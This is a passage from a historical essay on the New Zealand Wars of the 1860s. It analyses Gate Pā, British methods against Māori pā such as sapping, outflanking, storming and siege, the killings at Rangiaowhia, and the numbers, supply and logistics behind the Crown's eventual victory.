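Then they came under fire from defenders they could not see, and some were shot from covered trenches under their feet. Booth led many of the 43rd towards the smaller redoubt and was mortally wounded there. Hay was also mortally wounded. Captain Hamilton of HMS *Esk* brought up the reserve, climbed the parapet, called to his men to follow and was killed by a bullet through the head. According to an *Illustrated London News* account on NZETC, the first party was by then wavering without an officer to lead it, and half the reserve was still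 outside the works. Hundreds of men were now trying to get through one narrow gap.

The fighting was at close quarters. The New Zealand Gazette's official *Military Casualties List* includes a tomahawk blow to the head and a cutlass cut to the thigh. A double-barrelled shotgun, which could fire twice before reloading, suited a trench better than a long rifle with a bayonet. After a short lull the British suddenly ran, leaving many of their dead and wounded, and Māori came out through the breach with them.

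### Night

Cameron decided against a second assault. He had a trench dug within a hundred yards of the fort and planned to resume in the morning.

Wounded soldiers lay inside the pā calling for water. Hēni Te Kiri Karamū later said that she took some to Booth and several others, who drank it from her hands. Other accounts credit Taratoa. Ngātai, in a passage on NZETC, said only that "one of our people" went for water, and he ruled out a third candidate, Te Ipu, whose foot had been smashed. O'Malley sees no reason to doubt Hēni, and Simons thinks it possible that more than one person helped. Ngātai also told of a wounded officer who dropped his sword and braced himself to die when a Māori picked it up, but the man handed it back hilt first. The story fits the first rule of the code so neatly that Ngātai may have embellished it, but Cameron's despatch confirms the general picture. His troops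 found Booth and some others alive the next morning, and nobody had mistreated them or mutilated the dead. Booth, who died that night, first apologised to the general for failing to carry out his orders.

The garrison crept out in small parties through Greer's line. His posts heard them and fired volleys, but the defenders did not fire back and so did not reveal their positions. A few shots from the pā made it seem still occupied. Greer wrote that on such a wet, dark night only a close chain of sentries with strong support could have stopped them, and that he had far too few men for that.

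### Counting the losses

Writers give the British loss as either 31 killed and 80 wounded or 35 killed and 75 wounded. The two figures count the same casualties on different days. The official return in the New Zealand Gazette's *Military Despatch & Casualties* lists 28 killed outright and 83 wounded, and records how many of the wounded had since died.

| Unit | Killed outright | Wounded | Wounded who later died | All casualties |
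|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43rd Regiment | 14 | 27 | 6 | 41 |
| Naval Brigade | 11 | 30 | 1 | 41 |
| 68th Regiment | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Other regiments | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 28 | 83 | 7 | 111 |

Three of the seven who later died were officers. Counting these three among the dead raises the total from 28 to 31 and leaves 80 wounded. Counting the other four as well gives 35 dead and 76 wounded, one more than NZHistory's figure.

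At most 27 per cent of the 300-man storming party became casualties, although O'Malley and many others write that more than a third did. Their figure counts all 111 British casualties, including 20 from the 68th, which was on the far side of the pā, and nine from other regiments that did not supply the storming party. The 43rd and the Naval Brigade, which supplied both the storming party and the reserve, had 82 casualties. That is 27 per cent of the storming party if all 82 were in it, and 14 per cent of the 600 men in the storming party and reserve combined.

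Nobody recorded how many defenders the shells wounded, so a fair comparison between the bombardment and the assault should count only deaths. The 43rd and the Naval Brigade had 32 dead, which is 5 per cent of the 600 attackers or, at most, 11 per cent of the first 300. The attackers lost this share of their men in a few minutes, and it is similar to, or perhaps larger than, the share of the garrison killed by about nine hours of bombardment, which was no more than 6 per cent.

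Officers suffered the worst. Fourteen were hit, all from the two units that made the assault, and ten of them died. Nine officers whose units were to lead the attack had dined at the mission house the evening before, and only the surgeon, William Manley, survived the next day.

The battle was less one-sided than Ōhaeawai. Prickett found 24 named or recorded Māori dead and thinks the true number was about 30. That is nearly as many as the British lost, from a garrison about a seventh the size of Cameron's force. According to a newspaper report he cites, nine of the 19 men laid out the next morning had died in the swamp during the retreat, so more of the garrison may have died retreating than during the shelling.

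### Why did the British run?

Cameron wrote that he was "at a loss" to explain the repulse, except by the pā's confusing interior and the sudden fall of so many officers. Newspapers blamed cowardice, although the 43rd and the sailors had charged the breach under fire a few minutes earlier.

Belich argued in 1986 that Puhirake had set a trap in which the garrison defended the breach feebly, kept most of its people hidden while the British came in, and then fired on them at very close range. Pae Korokī also describes this as the plan. In their 2018 book on the battle, Simons and Buddy Mikaere, a descendant of one of the defenders, reject the idea of a trap and think events unfolded that way without a plan. O'Malley replies in Unsettling that Ngātai remembered an order from Puhirake to hold fire until the signal.

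There is no good reason to doubt the order, but it does not prove that Puhirake meant to let the British in. The defenders at Ōhaeawai had also held their fire, and they were trying to keep the soldiers out. Ngātai says that his side opened fire once the attackers were "well within range", before they reached the breach, and that they "still" came on, which suggests that the garrison was trying to stop the charge. His account is also an imperfect guide, because he was speaking 39 years later, through an interpreter, and Prickett found that an early typescript of the talk differs significantly from the printed version.

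The fort's silence probably made the British overconfident, but it did not prompt the assault. Cameron had spent the day making a breach for the attack, and the units that would lead it had known about it since the night before.

The trap theory also doesn't explain why many defenders tried to leave, since people carrying out a planned ambush would not have run out of the rear. Greer reported that a large group made "a determined rush" from the back of the pā. About 20 got past his men, who saw 16 of them fall, and the 68th drove the main body back inside. Ngātai says that those forced back then joined the men leaping up from the rifle pits and attacked the stormers with them. NZHistory reports that the British at the front mistook the returning defenders for reinforcements and panicked. If so, Cameron's precaution of posting the 68th behind the pā helped to defeat him. If the back had been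 open, many of the garrison might have left, and the British could have occupied the pā as they had Ruapekapeka.

Greer put the rush at about five o'clock, an hour after Cameron ordered the assault. If the rout was over by then, the returning defenders cannot have caused it. But both men gave round figures, and the columns needed time to form up and advance. Greer adds that it was very dark by the time he had reassembled his men, which in late April suggests a fight close to sunset. Ngātai, who was inside the pā, says the fight turned when the defenders returned, and the *Illustrated London News* also describes the two sides pouring out of the breach together.

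Eyewitness accounts agree most closely on a sequence of events that nobody fully controlled. Pene Taka's design for the pā hid the defenders and split up the attackers, who could not see where the fire was coming from. Most of the attackers' officers fell within minutes. The reserve then crowded into the only way out, and armed men appeared from the rear. Puhirake deserves credit for the concealment and for keeping the garrison disciplined through nine hours of shelling, but the evidence that he planned to let the British in is much weaker.

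## How British forces learned to defeat pā

British commanders had found several ways to deal with pā before Cameron's men ran from Gate Pā in April 1864. They had dug trenches towards Te Ārei, gone round Meremere and Pāterangi, and surrounded a garrison without water at Ōrākau. They had also stormed Rangiriri, where they lost more men than they would at Gate Pā. These methods worked best when they deprived the defenders of something a pā relied on, such as time to dig, an escape route, food and water, or an enemy willing to charge.

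### Digging forward: Te Ārei, 1860–61

Major General Pratt took over in Taranaki after the battle of Puketakauere, where the British lost 33 killed and 34 wounded in one morning, according to figures Foy cites. At the end of the year, Te Rangitāke's people and their allies held a series of positions inland from Waitara. The last, Te Ārei, stood in front of the old pā of Pukerangiora, and the Department of Conservation catalogue classes it as a barrier pā.

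Pratt approached by sap, a trench dug toward the pā. His soldiers piled the earth on the exposed side and dug at an angle to the defenders' line of fire, because bullets could have swept a trench that pointed straight at the pā. Cowan's *The British Sap at Te Arei* shows the trench in cross-section, with a traverse and gabions, wicker baskets that sappers filled with earth to make a quick wall. According to Te Ara, the troops often worked under heavy fire and built eight redoubts, six of them along several kilometres of trench.

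According to Leask's atlas, from Auckland University Press, the advance began with fighting at Matarikoriko on 29–31 December, reached the rifle pits at Huirangi by 1 February and ended at Te Ārei, where the last shots were fired on 18 March. The troops took eleven weeks to cover ground that a man could have walked in an hour or two. On 23 January a Māori force attacked one of the new forts, No. 3 Redoubt, and failed to take it. Pratt's method had reversed the usual roles, with Māori charging an earthwork and British soldiers firing from behind it.

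Foy counts 70 British casualties and as few as 30 Māori casualties in four months of these operations. Pratt's force suffered about as many casualties in those four months as Nelson's had in one morning at Puketakauere. Settlers were unimpressed, and one of their letters predicted that "General Pratt and his sappy procedure would absorb 10000 men".

Historians still disagree about whether the sap succeeded. Foy calls Pratt's methods "totally ineffective", because a sap can only trap defenders who are unable to leave, and these defenders walked back to the next position. He also says the digging tied up troops while raiders ruined the farms around New Plymouth, but he dates the destruction of 200 farms to October 1860 or earlier, before the long sap began. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Carey, who published a history of the conflict in 1863, thought the sap had probably ended the war. Hill finds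 Carey's conclusion convincing but thinks he gave the wrong reasons for it.

A truce came as the sap reached Te Ārei, but also after Wiremu Tāmihana, the Ngāti Hauā leader who had helped make Te Wherowhero King, had travelled to Taranaki and arranged a ceasefire. The sap let the British take ground without another defeat like Puketakauere and probably made a truce more attractive to the defenders. They could still leave by the rear, so it did not destroy their force.

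### Going round: Meremere and Pāterangi

When Cameron invaded the Waikato in July 1863, the Kīngitanga blocked the way south with a line of positions about 22 kilometres long, from Pukekawa through Meremere to Paparata. No more than about 1,500 people held it at any time. Small parties also slipped past it to attack the road from Auckland. Cameron wrote on 30 July that guarding the road took so many men that he could not advance without reinforcements. On 7 September about 100 Ngāti Maniapoto fighters sacked the depot at Camerontown and destroyed 40 tons of stores, according to Foy.

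The line held for more than three months, but the Kīngitanga could not block the Waikato River, which ran past Meremere. They had only three old ships' guns to use against armoured steamers. On 31 October Cameron's steamers landed troops about 15 kilometres upstream, behind the fort, and the garrison left the next day. The British had taken a major position without an assault, but the garrison was free to fight again, and three weeks later the Kīngitanga made its next stand at Rangiriri.

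After Rangiriri fell, the Kīngitanga abandoned its capital, Ngāruawāhia, in December, then built its strongest line yet at Pāterangi. According to Cowan's history, on NZETC, Kīngitanga leaders expected Cameron to target their main source of food, the fields around Rangiaowhia, and fortified the main approaches. Foy describes four large pā spread over five miles and placed to support one another. Cameron had about 7,000 men but used more than half to guard his supplies, which left about 3,000 for an attack.

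Scouts from the Forest Rangers, a colonial unit raised in August 1863 to fight in the bush, studied the works. One of their officers, Gustavus von Tempsky, called Pāterangi "a fearful place to storm". Cameron evidently agreed. For weeks the two sides sniped at long range and the British guns fired occasional shells, according to Cowan's *The New Zealand wars*. The main break came on 11 February, when Māori fired on soldiers who were bathing in the Mangapiko River. (Foy dates this to the 14th, but the despatches he cites were written on the 12th.)

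Two guides, James Edwards and John Gage, gave Cameron a way around the defences. Cowan explains in *The New Zealand wars* that both men were of mixed Māori and European descent, had lived at Rangiaowhia and Kihikihi before the war, and knew the country. On the night of 20 February about 1,230 men filed past the end of the defences. In a despatch printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Military Operations Reports*, Cameron wrote that the march "could not have been undertaken" without Edwards. The column passed through the mission settlement at Te Awamutu and reached Rangiaowhia early on Sunday 21 February, where the cavalry rode in first.

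The raid made the Pāterangi line useless without anyone attacking it. Its defenders had to either stay behind their trenches without their main food supply or come out to fight, and many came out. Cowan's *The Old Frontier* describes how the British shelled them on Hairini Hill, near Rangiaowhia, drove them off with a bayonet charge and then looted the village. The rest of the garrison abandoned Pāterangi. The trenches had deterred Cameron from attacking them, as intended. But a barrier pā has to protect something behind it, so the garrison, unlike Kawiti's people at Ruapekapeka, could not ignore an enemy who got past.

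### The killings at Rangiaowhia

Nobody disputes that British and colonial troops killed people at Rangiaowhia who were not soldiers in any ordinary sense, but people disagree about how many they killed and whether the troops should have been there.

The worst of the violence took place at a single house. The people inside shot Colonel Marmaduke Nixon, who commanded the colonial cavalry, and the troops besieged them until, in Cowan's words, the "heroic little garrison" was annihilated. Cowan also writes that an old man came out holding up a white blanket and soldiers shot him as officers called out to spare him. The house burned down. *Waikato War*, an online article, gives an official toll of 12 Māori dead and unofficial estimates of more than 100. The official figure may well be too low because it came from the force that did the killing, but that does not mean the highest estimates are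 right.

In *Soldiers, Scouts & Spies*, Simons quotes the military historian Richard Taylor's view that the village of Rangiaowhia was a "legitimate target". In a review of the book, O'Malley (2019) objects that it was an open, undefended settlement. Most of its people were women, children and elderly men, who had reason to think it was a sanctuary. Foy mentions a statement by the Waikato chief Whitiora Te Kumete, which some writers take as evidence that Cameron had agreed to leave the village alone. Foy thinks it very unlikely that a general would have promised to spare such a target, but offers no other evidence against the claim.

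Cameron had a clear military reason to seize Rangiaowhia's fields and stores, which fed the garrison at Pāterangi, but that does not justify shooting the people who lived there. The danger to them was foreseeable. O'Malley quotes the military historian Pugsley, who calls the deaths "the inevitable consequence of soldiers attacking an unarmed settlement".

### Storming at a price: Rangiriri, 20–21 November 1863

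Rangiriri, between Meremere and Ngāruawāhia, was the one fortified line in the Waikato that Cameron attacked head-on. The chief Te Wharepu directed the digging of a double ditch and bank across a ridge between the Waikato River and a small lake. The line had no palisade. Another line of trenches faced the river to oppose a landing, and a separate earthwork stood on a spur about 500 yards to the rear. A square redoubt with an unusually wide ditch stood on the crest of the ridge. Its bank rose 17 or 18 feet from the bottom of the ditch, according to Cowan's *The New Zealand wars*.

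About 500 people defended the front, the river trenches and the spur. Cowan puts the front alone at three-quarters of a mile long, although others describe it as about 500 metres. Even at the shorter length, the garrison was too small to hold all three in strength at the same time.

Cameron inspected Rangiriri from the steamer *Pioneer* two days before the attack and saw enough to plan a landing behind it, though he apparently could not see from the river how strong the central redoubt was. Foy is therefore wrong to accuse the British of doing no reconnaissance.

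Cameron had a sound plan to attack from the north with about 850 men while the steamers landed another 320, from the 40th Regiment, in the rear, with some 200 sailors and marines in support. But the flooded river and strong wind kept the *Pioneer* from reaching her anchorage. Three Armstrong guns and the gunboats shelled the position for nearly two hours, which hurt people crowded in the trenches but did little harm to the earthworks. By a quarter to five the 40th had still not landed. Cameron feared that darkness would let the garrison escape, as it had at Meremere, so he attacked without them.

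The 65th Regiment, on the river side, took the first line of trenches and then the second with the bayonet. Many defenders fell back into the central redoubt, while others fled through the swamps and across the lake. The 40th finally landed and captured the spur behind. The British now held almost everything except the redoubt, and they should probably have stopped attacking at that point.

The infantry tried to storm the pā, but their ladders were too short. Cameron then sent in 36 artillerymen armed with revolvers and swords. Their leader, Captain Mercer, was fatally shot through the mouth. Ninety sailors tried next, with rifles and cutlasses, and a few reached the top of the bank before the defenders drove them back. Another party of sailors threw hand grenades over the parapet without effect. Cowan calls the order to the artillerymen "most extraordinary". Gunners were expensive to train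 and had no special skill at climbing walls.

Soldiers and sailors spent the night in the wet ditch, and many of the defenders escaped in the dark. The Royal Engineers dug under a corner of the parapet to blow it up, but discovered that someone had left the fuses on the *Pioneer*, so they continued with picks and shovels.

Cowan's figures add up to 128 British casualties, about 9 per cent of Cameron's force. Of these, 47 died. The British buried 36 Māori dead, and Cowan estimates the full number at 40 to 50, including people who died in the swamps. A shell fragment killed at least one of the women in the redoubt.

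### The white flag

Shortly after daybreak the garrison stopped firing and raised a white flag. By the end of the morning the British had taken 183 prisoners and 175 firearms. Major General James Alexander writes in *Bush Fighting* (New Zealand Electronic Text Collection), his account from the British side, that the defenders simply hoisted the flag and surrendered. Cowan similarly writes that an interpreter went forward and, after some discussion, the chiefs agreed to submit unconditionally.

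Belich argues instead that the garrison raised the flag to discuss terms, and that Cameron's officers took advantage of the pause to get inside and demand the defenders' weapons. Both sides knew by then that a white flag did not always mean surrender. Foy thinks the defenders misjudged how the British would interpret the flag.

Cowan also printed the recollection of a Ngāti Tamaoho veteran, who said the defenders gave up because they had run out of ammunition. In this version, the senior chief, Ta Kerei te Rau-angaanga, told the interpreter there would be no peace, asked the British for gunpowder to continue the fight, and surrendered only when the interpreter refused. Belich rejects the claim about ammunition and says most of the evidence points to a plentiful supply.

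The veteran's story nevertheless supports Belich on the main point. If Ta Kerei was still saying "We will fight on" after the flag had gone up, nobody had yet decided to surrender. That doesn't settle whether the garrison could have held out. Troops surrounded the redoubt and engineers were digging away its wall, but a relief force under Wiremu Tāmihana was close by. Tāmihana wanted to give up when he heard the news, and sent his greenstone mere, a short club, to Cameron as a token of peace. His men refused to hand over their weapons and withdrew with him.

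The dead and the prisoners made up nearly half the garrison and more than a tenth of the Kīngitanga's available fighters, who, according to Foy, rarely numbered more than 2,000. Earlier garrisons had escaped when they lost a fort, but at Rangiriri the British got behind the defenders before nightfall, so a large part of the garrison could not leave. The government held the prisoners without charge or trial, first on a hulk in Auckland Harbour and then on Kawau Island. They escaped in September 1864, using spades as paddles.

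### Surrounding a garrison: Ōrākau, 31 March–2 April 1864

Six weeks after Rangiaowhia, about 300 people dug in among peach trees at Ōrākau, a few miles to the south-east. Rewi Maniapoto, the Ngāti Maniapoto leader, had asked other tribes for help, and a strong party had come from the Urewera mountains to the east. According to Foy, Rewi thought the site too exposed, but the others outvoted him. The fort stood on open ground, with no water inside and no safe way out.

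Foy attributes this choice to the visitors' religious fanaticism. *Waikato War* records a more practical argument, that the visitors' guns and ammunition were "too heavy to carry all this way for nothing". A coalition could stay together only if its members got the fight they had come for, even when the most experienced commander present advised against it.

The British discovered the pā on 30 March, before the builders had finished it. Brigadier General George Carey (not the historian of the Taranaki war) set out that night with three columns. Major Blyth took 250 men on a long detour, crossing and recrossing the Pūniu River in the dark, to get behind the pā before dawn. The 65th Regiment went to the left and Carey advanced in the centre. Captain Ring's advance guard rushed the pā as soon as it arrived, but the defenders drove it back.

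Carey then stopped the assaults, and for two days his men dug a sap towards the pā while others kept up fire from all sides. Pratt had used the same technique at Te Ārei in Taranaki, where the slow advance suited the defenders because they could withdraw. The garrison at Ōrākau could not withdraw and had no water, so its position worsened with every hour of digging.

On 2 April the guns breached the outer defences. The garrison came out together and broke through the southern side of the British ring, heading for the Pūniu. The British outnumbered them several times over but had not closed every gap. The garrison had been without water for days and now had to cross open country in daylight, pursued by cavalry and the Forest Rangers. According to Foy, prisoners later said that the Rangers had done much of the killing. Estimates of the Māori dead run to about 150, half the garrison.

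Earlier garrisons had usually left at night, before the British were ready to follow, or had forest close behind them, as Kawiti's people did at Ruapekapeka. At Ōrākau the defenders had to run some distance to reach cover.

### Striking before the trenches were ready: Te Ranga, 21 June 1864

After Gate Pā, Cameron took 700 men back to Auckland and left Colonel Greer at Tauranga with orders to stay on the defensive. Some Ngāi Te Rangi began handing in their guns. Then reinforcements arrived from Ngāti Pikiao and Ngāti Porou, and in June Rāwiri Puhirake and his allies chose a new position on a ridge at Te Ranga, about five kilometres inland from Gate Pā.

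On 21 June Greer was out with about 600 men when he found about 500 Māori digging trenches. He saw that any delay would give them time to dig deeper. He sent to camp for reinforcements and had his men spread out and fire on the trenches to pin the defenders down. About two hours later another 220 men arrived with one Armstrong gun, and he ordered a charge.

The defenders fired their shotguns but had little time to reload before the soldiers reached them. The defenders had no fence to stop the rush, and their trenches were too shallow and incomplete to hide or protect them properly. The two sides fought hand to hand, bayonets against short clubs. Puhirake died, and the survivors fled. The British lost 13 killed and 39 wounded, while estimates of the Māori dead range from 83 to about 120.

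The troops included the 43rd Regiment, which had run from Gate Pā less than eight weeks earlier. Greer won with the kind of frontal charge that had failed so badly at Ōhaeawai, so British tactics had not become more sophisticated. The difference was that the fort was unfinished. Puhirake's people had worked on Gate Pā for 12 days within sight of a British camp that had orders not to attack, and at Te Ranga they had apparently counted on being left alone again.

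Māori could build earthworks quickly enough to make pā easy to replace, but the work still took days. A half-finished trench was in some ways worse than none, because it gathered people in one place without protecting them.

### Guides, scouts and the Forest Rangers

At Ōhaeawai, Despard knew almost nothing about the fort and refused to listen to people who did. *Military Intelligence in the New Zealand Wars, 1845-1864* (Simons, 2012) traces a slow improvement after that. Officials, missionaries, settlers and Māori who supported the government passed on what they knew of tracks and tribal politics, and the army added reconnaissance by cavalry and river steamer. Simons rates the system as "moderately effective" by 1864.

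Intelligence was of modest help to the British in these battles. Reconnaissance by steamer showed Cameron how to get behind Rangiriri but not how strong its redoubt was. At Pāterangi, scouts told him where not to attack, and Edwards showed him the way round it. The Forest Rangers had raided around Ōrākau in February, so Carey's officers knew something of the ground before the siege.

Simons finds that Māori opponents of the Crown generally had better information than the British. They visited British camps and could read about the government's intentions in the newspapers. Despite this knowledge, the defenders of Pāterangi failed to notice more than a thousand men and their horses passing in the night. O'Malley complains that Simons's later book relies too much on Pākehā perspectives. The Māori record is thin, so it is hard to say what the Pāterangi garrison knew or expected.

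Foy argues more broadly that military success in these wars depended on irregular warfare. His best evidence comes from the first months of the Waikato invasion. Small Māori parties tied down hundreds of soldiers in redoubts along the road and delayed the advance, and regular troops could not catch them in the bush. The colony responded by forming the Forest Rangers, under William Jackson and von Tempsky. According to Foy, the Rangers were chosen for their experience of the bush and could stay out for long periods without a supply line, and their officers trained them to act on their own initiative. They ambushed raiding parties in the Hunua Ranges, and von Tempsky and another officer crept into the fortifications at Paparata by night to study them. Foy thinks the defenders abandoned Paparata because they found traces of this visit.

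Foy's account of the Rangers relies heavily on the memoranda of von Tempsky, who was immodest about his unit. Cowan also records failures, including a "fruitless march" by night after the British occupied Kihikihi. Foy gives the Rangers much of the credit for the plan at Pāterangi, whereas Cameron's despatch singles out Edwards, who worked for the government's Native Department.

The more serious difficulty is that Foy defines "irregular" too broadly. He applies it to any tactic, unit or idea outside conventional military doctrine, and includes getting round an enemy to strike at his supplies, which European generals had done for centuries. He even classes Captain Cracroft's sailors at Kaipopo as partisans because they travelled light and attacked from an unexpected direction. If almost any attack that avoids the enemy's strongest point counts as irregular, it is not surprising that most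 successful attacks fit the definition.

The narrower claim that irregular units decided the outcome is easier to test, and it mostly fails. Steamers and regular troops forced Māori to abandon Meremere. Regulars and sailors took Rangiriri, with heavy losses and with the help of a disputed surrender. At Ōrākau the Rangers helped surround the pā and led the pursuit, but thirst, artillery and a sap forced the garrison out, and Foy accepts that sapping was conventional. His case studies also leave out the Tauranga campaign, in which regular infantry won at Te Ranga with a bayonet charge.

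## Numbers, supply and allies: why the Crown won

The Crown could lose battles and continue the war. The 43rd Regiment recovered from Gate Pā in time to fight at Te Ranga, but the Kīngitanga could not replace the people it lost at Rangiriri. Better British tactics explain part of the outcome, but the Crown also had far more fighters and could keep them fed for much longer.

### How large was the Crown's army?

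Belich (1986), in *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict*, puts the British force in the Waikato War at 18,000. Prickett's Department of Conservation catalogue of fortifications gives a peak of more than 11,000 British troops in New Zealand in early 1864. Leask dates the peak to mid-1864, with 10,000 soldiers and 1,200 crew on six warships, and counts another 12,000 men in colonial forces across the North Island.

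Leask's figures give 11,200 imperial soldiers and sailors, which is close to Prickett's number if Prickett also counted sailors. With colonial forces, Leask's total is 23,200. Belich's 18,000 would cover all the imperial soldiers and sailors and about 6,800 colonial troops. He probably counted the colonial units that served in the Waikato and left out militia elsewhere, though he may have meant everyone who served at some point in the campaign. *Post-Colonialism and the Reinterpretation of New Zealand's Colonial Narrative* quotes Belich stressing how large the wars were relative to the country's population. His figure of 18,000 men equalled nearly a third of the Māori population in 1858.

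Leask's total for the Crown is 5.8 times the roughly 4,000 people the Kīngitanga mobilised, and 11.6 times the 2,000 it could keep in the field at once. If only imperial soldiers and sailors count, the ratios fall to 2.8 and 5.6. The ratio of 11.6 is misleading because it counts every listed militiaman, including many who never left their own district, but only the Māori who were in the field. The dates don't match either, since the Crown's total is for mid-1864, when the fighting in the Waikato was over.

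Far fewer of the Crown's men were ever free to attack. Richard Taylor's *British Logistics in the New Zealand Wars, 1845-66* (2004) cites Belich's estimate that by October 1863 the road from Auckland to the front occupied 80 per cent of Cameron's available force. These men escorted convoys, held posts or patrolled. At that rate an army of 10,000 could attack with 2,000, as many as the Kīngitanga could keep in the field. The proportion free to attack rose once the army had steamers on the Waikato River, but at Pāterangi it was still less than half.

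The odds at single battles varied widely. The figures below are approximate, and those for Ōhaeawai include Nene's men.

| Battle | Crown force | Māori force | Crown fighters per Māori opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ōhaeawai, 1845 | 900–1,000 | 100–300 | 3 to 10 | Assault failed |
| Rangiriri, 1863 | 1,370 | 500 | 2.7 | British captured it |
| Pāterangi, 1864 | 3,000 free to attack | 2,000 | 1.5 | British went round it |
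| Hairini, 1864 | 1,200 | over 500 | up to 2.4 | British won |
| Gate Pā, 1864 | 1,700 | 200–250 | 7 to 8.5 | Assault failed |
| Te Ranga, 1864 | 820 | 500 | 1.6 | British won |

The British won at Te Ranga with some of their worst numerical odds, after failing at Gate Pā with some of their best. Extra men helped little when they all had to go through one gap in a parapet. They helped much more over a whole campaign, because Cameron could lose a battle and still guard his road, hold the ground he had taken and attack again. British casualties at Rangiriri were little more than 1 per cent of the imperial force at its peak, while the Kīngitanga lost more than a tenth of its available fighters there.

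### Fighters who were also farmers

Cameron's invasion lasted from July 1863 to April 1864 and covered both the spring planting and the autumn harvest. Māori men digging trenches at Meremere in October could not also plant potatoes. The historian Keith Sinclair, in his review of Belich's *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict*, ranks the victories of these part-time soldiers among the most remarkable against any European army.

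The Kīngitanga used what historians call the shift system. A war party came to the front, served for a time and went home to work while another took its place. If each fighter spent half his time at home, keeping 1,500 on the Meremere line took 3,000 people, three-quarters of everyone the movement mobilised. Longer shifts would have kept more fighters in the trenches but left fewer people to grow the next year's food. Taylor thinks the system probably created as many problems as it solved. The same people also had to build Meremere, Rangiriri and Pāterangi within a few months.

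Stored food was easily lost because it was hard to move. Major Bridge wrote in his diary that the garrison abandoned enough potatoes and maize for six months when it left Ōhaeawai in 1845. Taylor believes this loss must have hurt the Māori cause badly and complains that other historians have ignored it. But the loss did not stop Kawiti from finishing a bigger fort and defending it that summer. The losses of 1864 were worse because the British stayed. At Rangiaowhia and Kihikihi they took 3,000 acres of wheat and vegetables, including enough potatoes to feed their whole field force through the coming winter.

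Māori were also short of ammunition, and the Crown tried to close supply routes into the Waikato. Warships blockaded the Firth of Thames and the western Bay of Plenty, and the gunboat *Sandfly* captured a 20-ton Māori cutter carrying provisions. Hitiri Te Paerata, who survived the siege of Ōrākau, recalled that the defenders ran out of bullets and fired peach stones and plugs of wood. The troops outside received some 40,000 rifle cartridges in one day, about 130 for every person in the pā.

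Taylor argues that the Māori had lost at Ōrākau before the fighting began, because Cameron had already taken their food. That can explain why the garrison had little to eat, but not why it lacked bullets, and the lack of water came from the choice of site. Not every Māori force ran short of supplies, either. Belich suggests that the Kīngitanga may have left its last strongholds, on Maungatautari, because supplies had run out, but Taylor rejects this because the district was well cultivated and the troops found ploughs there.

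### What the forts show

Prickett's Department of Conservation catalogue lists 505 fortifications from the wars, 322 European and 183 Māori. The Waikato had 59 European and 23 Māori fortifications, and the Auckland area had 40 and one. In the Bay of Plenty, however, Māori built 38 and Europeans 18, partly because Māori fought on both sides there.

These totals are a poor measure of fighting strength. Excluding the 19 pā of the Puketapu feud, which was between Māori groups, raises the Crown's lead from 1.8:1 to almost 2:1. Some Māori works also belonged to the government's allies, including Te Niho-o-te-Kiore and Kohi-a-tau in the Bay of Plenty. But Prickett thinks Māori works are the largest gap in his list, because European writers described their own posts more often and a square redoubt is easier to recognise on the ground than an irregular pā. The European total also includes posts from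 the 20 years after the Waikato War, when the colony kept a fortified frontier there.

Māori built about 30 pā in the single year of the First Taranaki War, but in 1868 Tītokowaru relied on only three as he advanced on Whanganui. The colonists, meanwhile, built eight redoubts as refuges near the town and ten more in the Rangitīkei district. Prickett explains that Māori leaders in the later wars needed to economise and seldom had enough fighters to hold a fixed position. He adds that the Kīngitanga could not spare enough people for the great lines in the Waikato for longer than one spring and summer.

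The smaller number of forts fits what is known about the shortage of fighters, but would not prove weakness on its own. Tītokowaru may have preferred to concentrate his people, and Prickett acknowledges that the Whanganui list may be incomplete.

### Feeding the Crown's army

The British spent more than a year preparing to supply an invasion of the Waikato before it began. From late December 1861, troops built the Great South Road from Auckland to the Mangatāwhiri Stream, the northern boundary of the Waikato. They laid planks side by side and covered them with broken stone so that carts could use the road in winter. They finished it in March 1863, at a cost of £40,000.

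The commissariat, the department that fed and supplied the army, set up its own Transport Corps in 1861. It used soldiers as drivers because a soldier cost one shilling a day and a civilian eight, and because it could order soldiers into enemy territory. Between July and December 1863 the corps in Auckland province grew from 230 men and 228 horses to 719 men and 926 horses. There was little fodder along the route, so the army had to carry in most of the animals' oats and hay, which took more carts and therefore more animals.

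Beyond the road, many of the supplies travelled on the Waikato River. The colony bought the steamers *Avon* and *Pioneer*, fitted them with armour and guns, and ordered two more from Sydney. By March 1864 a sack of flour going from Auckland to Te Awamutu passed through ten stages, by cart, hired boat, rowing boat, canoe, steamer and packhorse. Taylor's distances for these stages add up to 266 kilometres. Some goods were handled sixteen times before they reached Ngāruawāhia, about two-thirds of the way along, and thieves had many chances to steal the rum. The navy eventually refused to take responsibility for the cargoes.

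The supply system nearly failed on 8 February 1864, when the *Avon* hit a snag in the Waipā River and sank with ten days' supplies while Cameron's army was in front of Pāterangi. Māori allies carried food up the Waipā by canoe, and the army drew on depots it had set up at short intervals behind the advance. The replacement steamer, the *Koheroa*, had arrived from Sydney in pieces. According to Leask, workers at Port Waikato had driven its first rivets only on 4 January. It ran aground on its way upriver, went back for repairs and reached the army on 14 February with five days' supplies. Cameron and his naval commander later said that a few more days' delay would have forced the army to fall back.

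The supply line was therefore the Crown's weakest point, and for three months the Kīngitanga had attacked it with great success. After September 1863 the raids almost stopped. The Forest Ranger von Tempsky could not understand why Māori did not ambush boats and convoys all along the Waipā. One Māori veteran said the war councils had forbidden it because killing stragglers does not win wars. Taylor mentions two other possible reasons, the arrival of armed steamers and of new militia to guard the road. The shortage of fighters probably contributed too, since people holding trenches at Meremere or Pāterangi could not also raid the road.

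The colony, too, needed the same men to fight and to work. By late October 1863 nearly every Auckland man between 15 and 54 was on active duty, including the boat builders, harness makers and bakers whom the commissariat depended on. One militia company of 102 men contained five blacksmiths, two shipwrights and a boat builder. But unlike the Kīngitanga, the colony could bring in replacements. It recruited militia in Australia, and as they arrived it could send the Aucklanders back to work.

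### Who paid

The British government controlled the regiments and much of the money, and it watched the cost. In January 1863 the War Office objected that the Transport Corps' accounts left out the drivers' wages. It suspected that, with wages included, the corps would cost several times as much as hired carts. Cameron replied that hiring would be enormously expensive around Auckland, and that in Taranaki he usually needed a magistrate's warrant to get any carts at all. The War Office had already told the colony to pay for the corps' expansion.

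Governor Grey had a strong reason to keep British regiments in the country, because Britain bore much of their cost. In a review of O'Malley's *The Invasion of the Waikato*, Pugsley (2026) argues that the outbreak of war guaranteed that the regiments already in New Zealand would stay, and let Grey obtain three more from India. But most of the imperial troops had left by the end of 1866, according to Simons, and in 1867 the colony adopted a policy of self-reliance in defence.

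### A growing colony and a shrinking people

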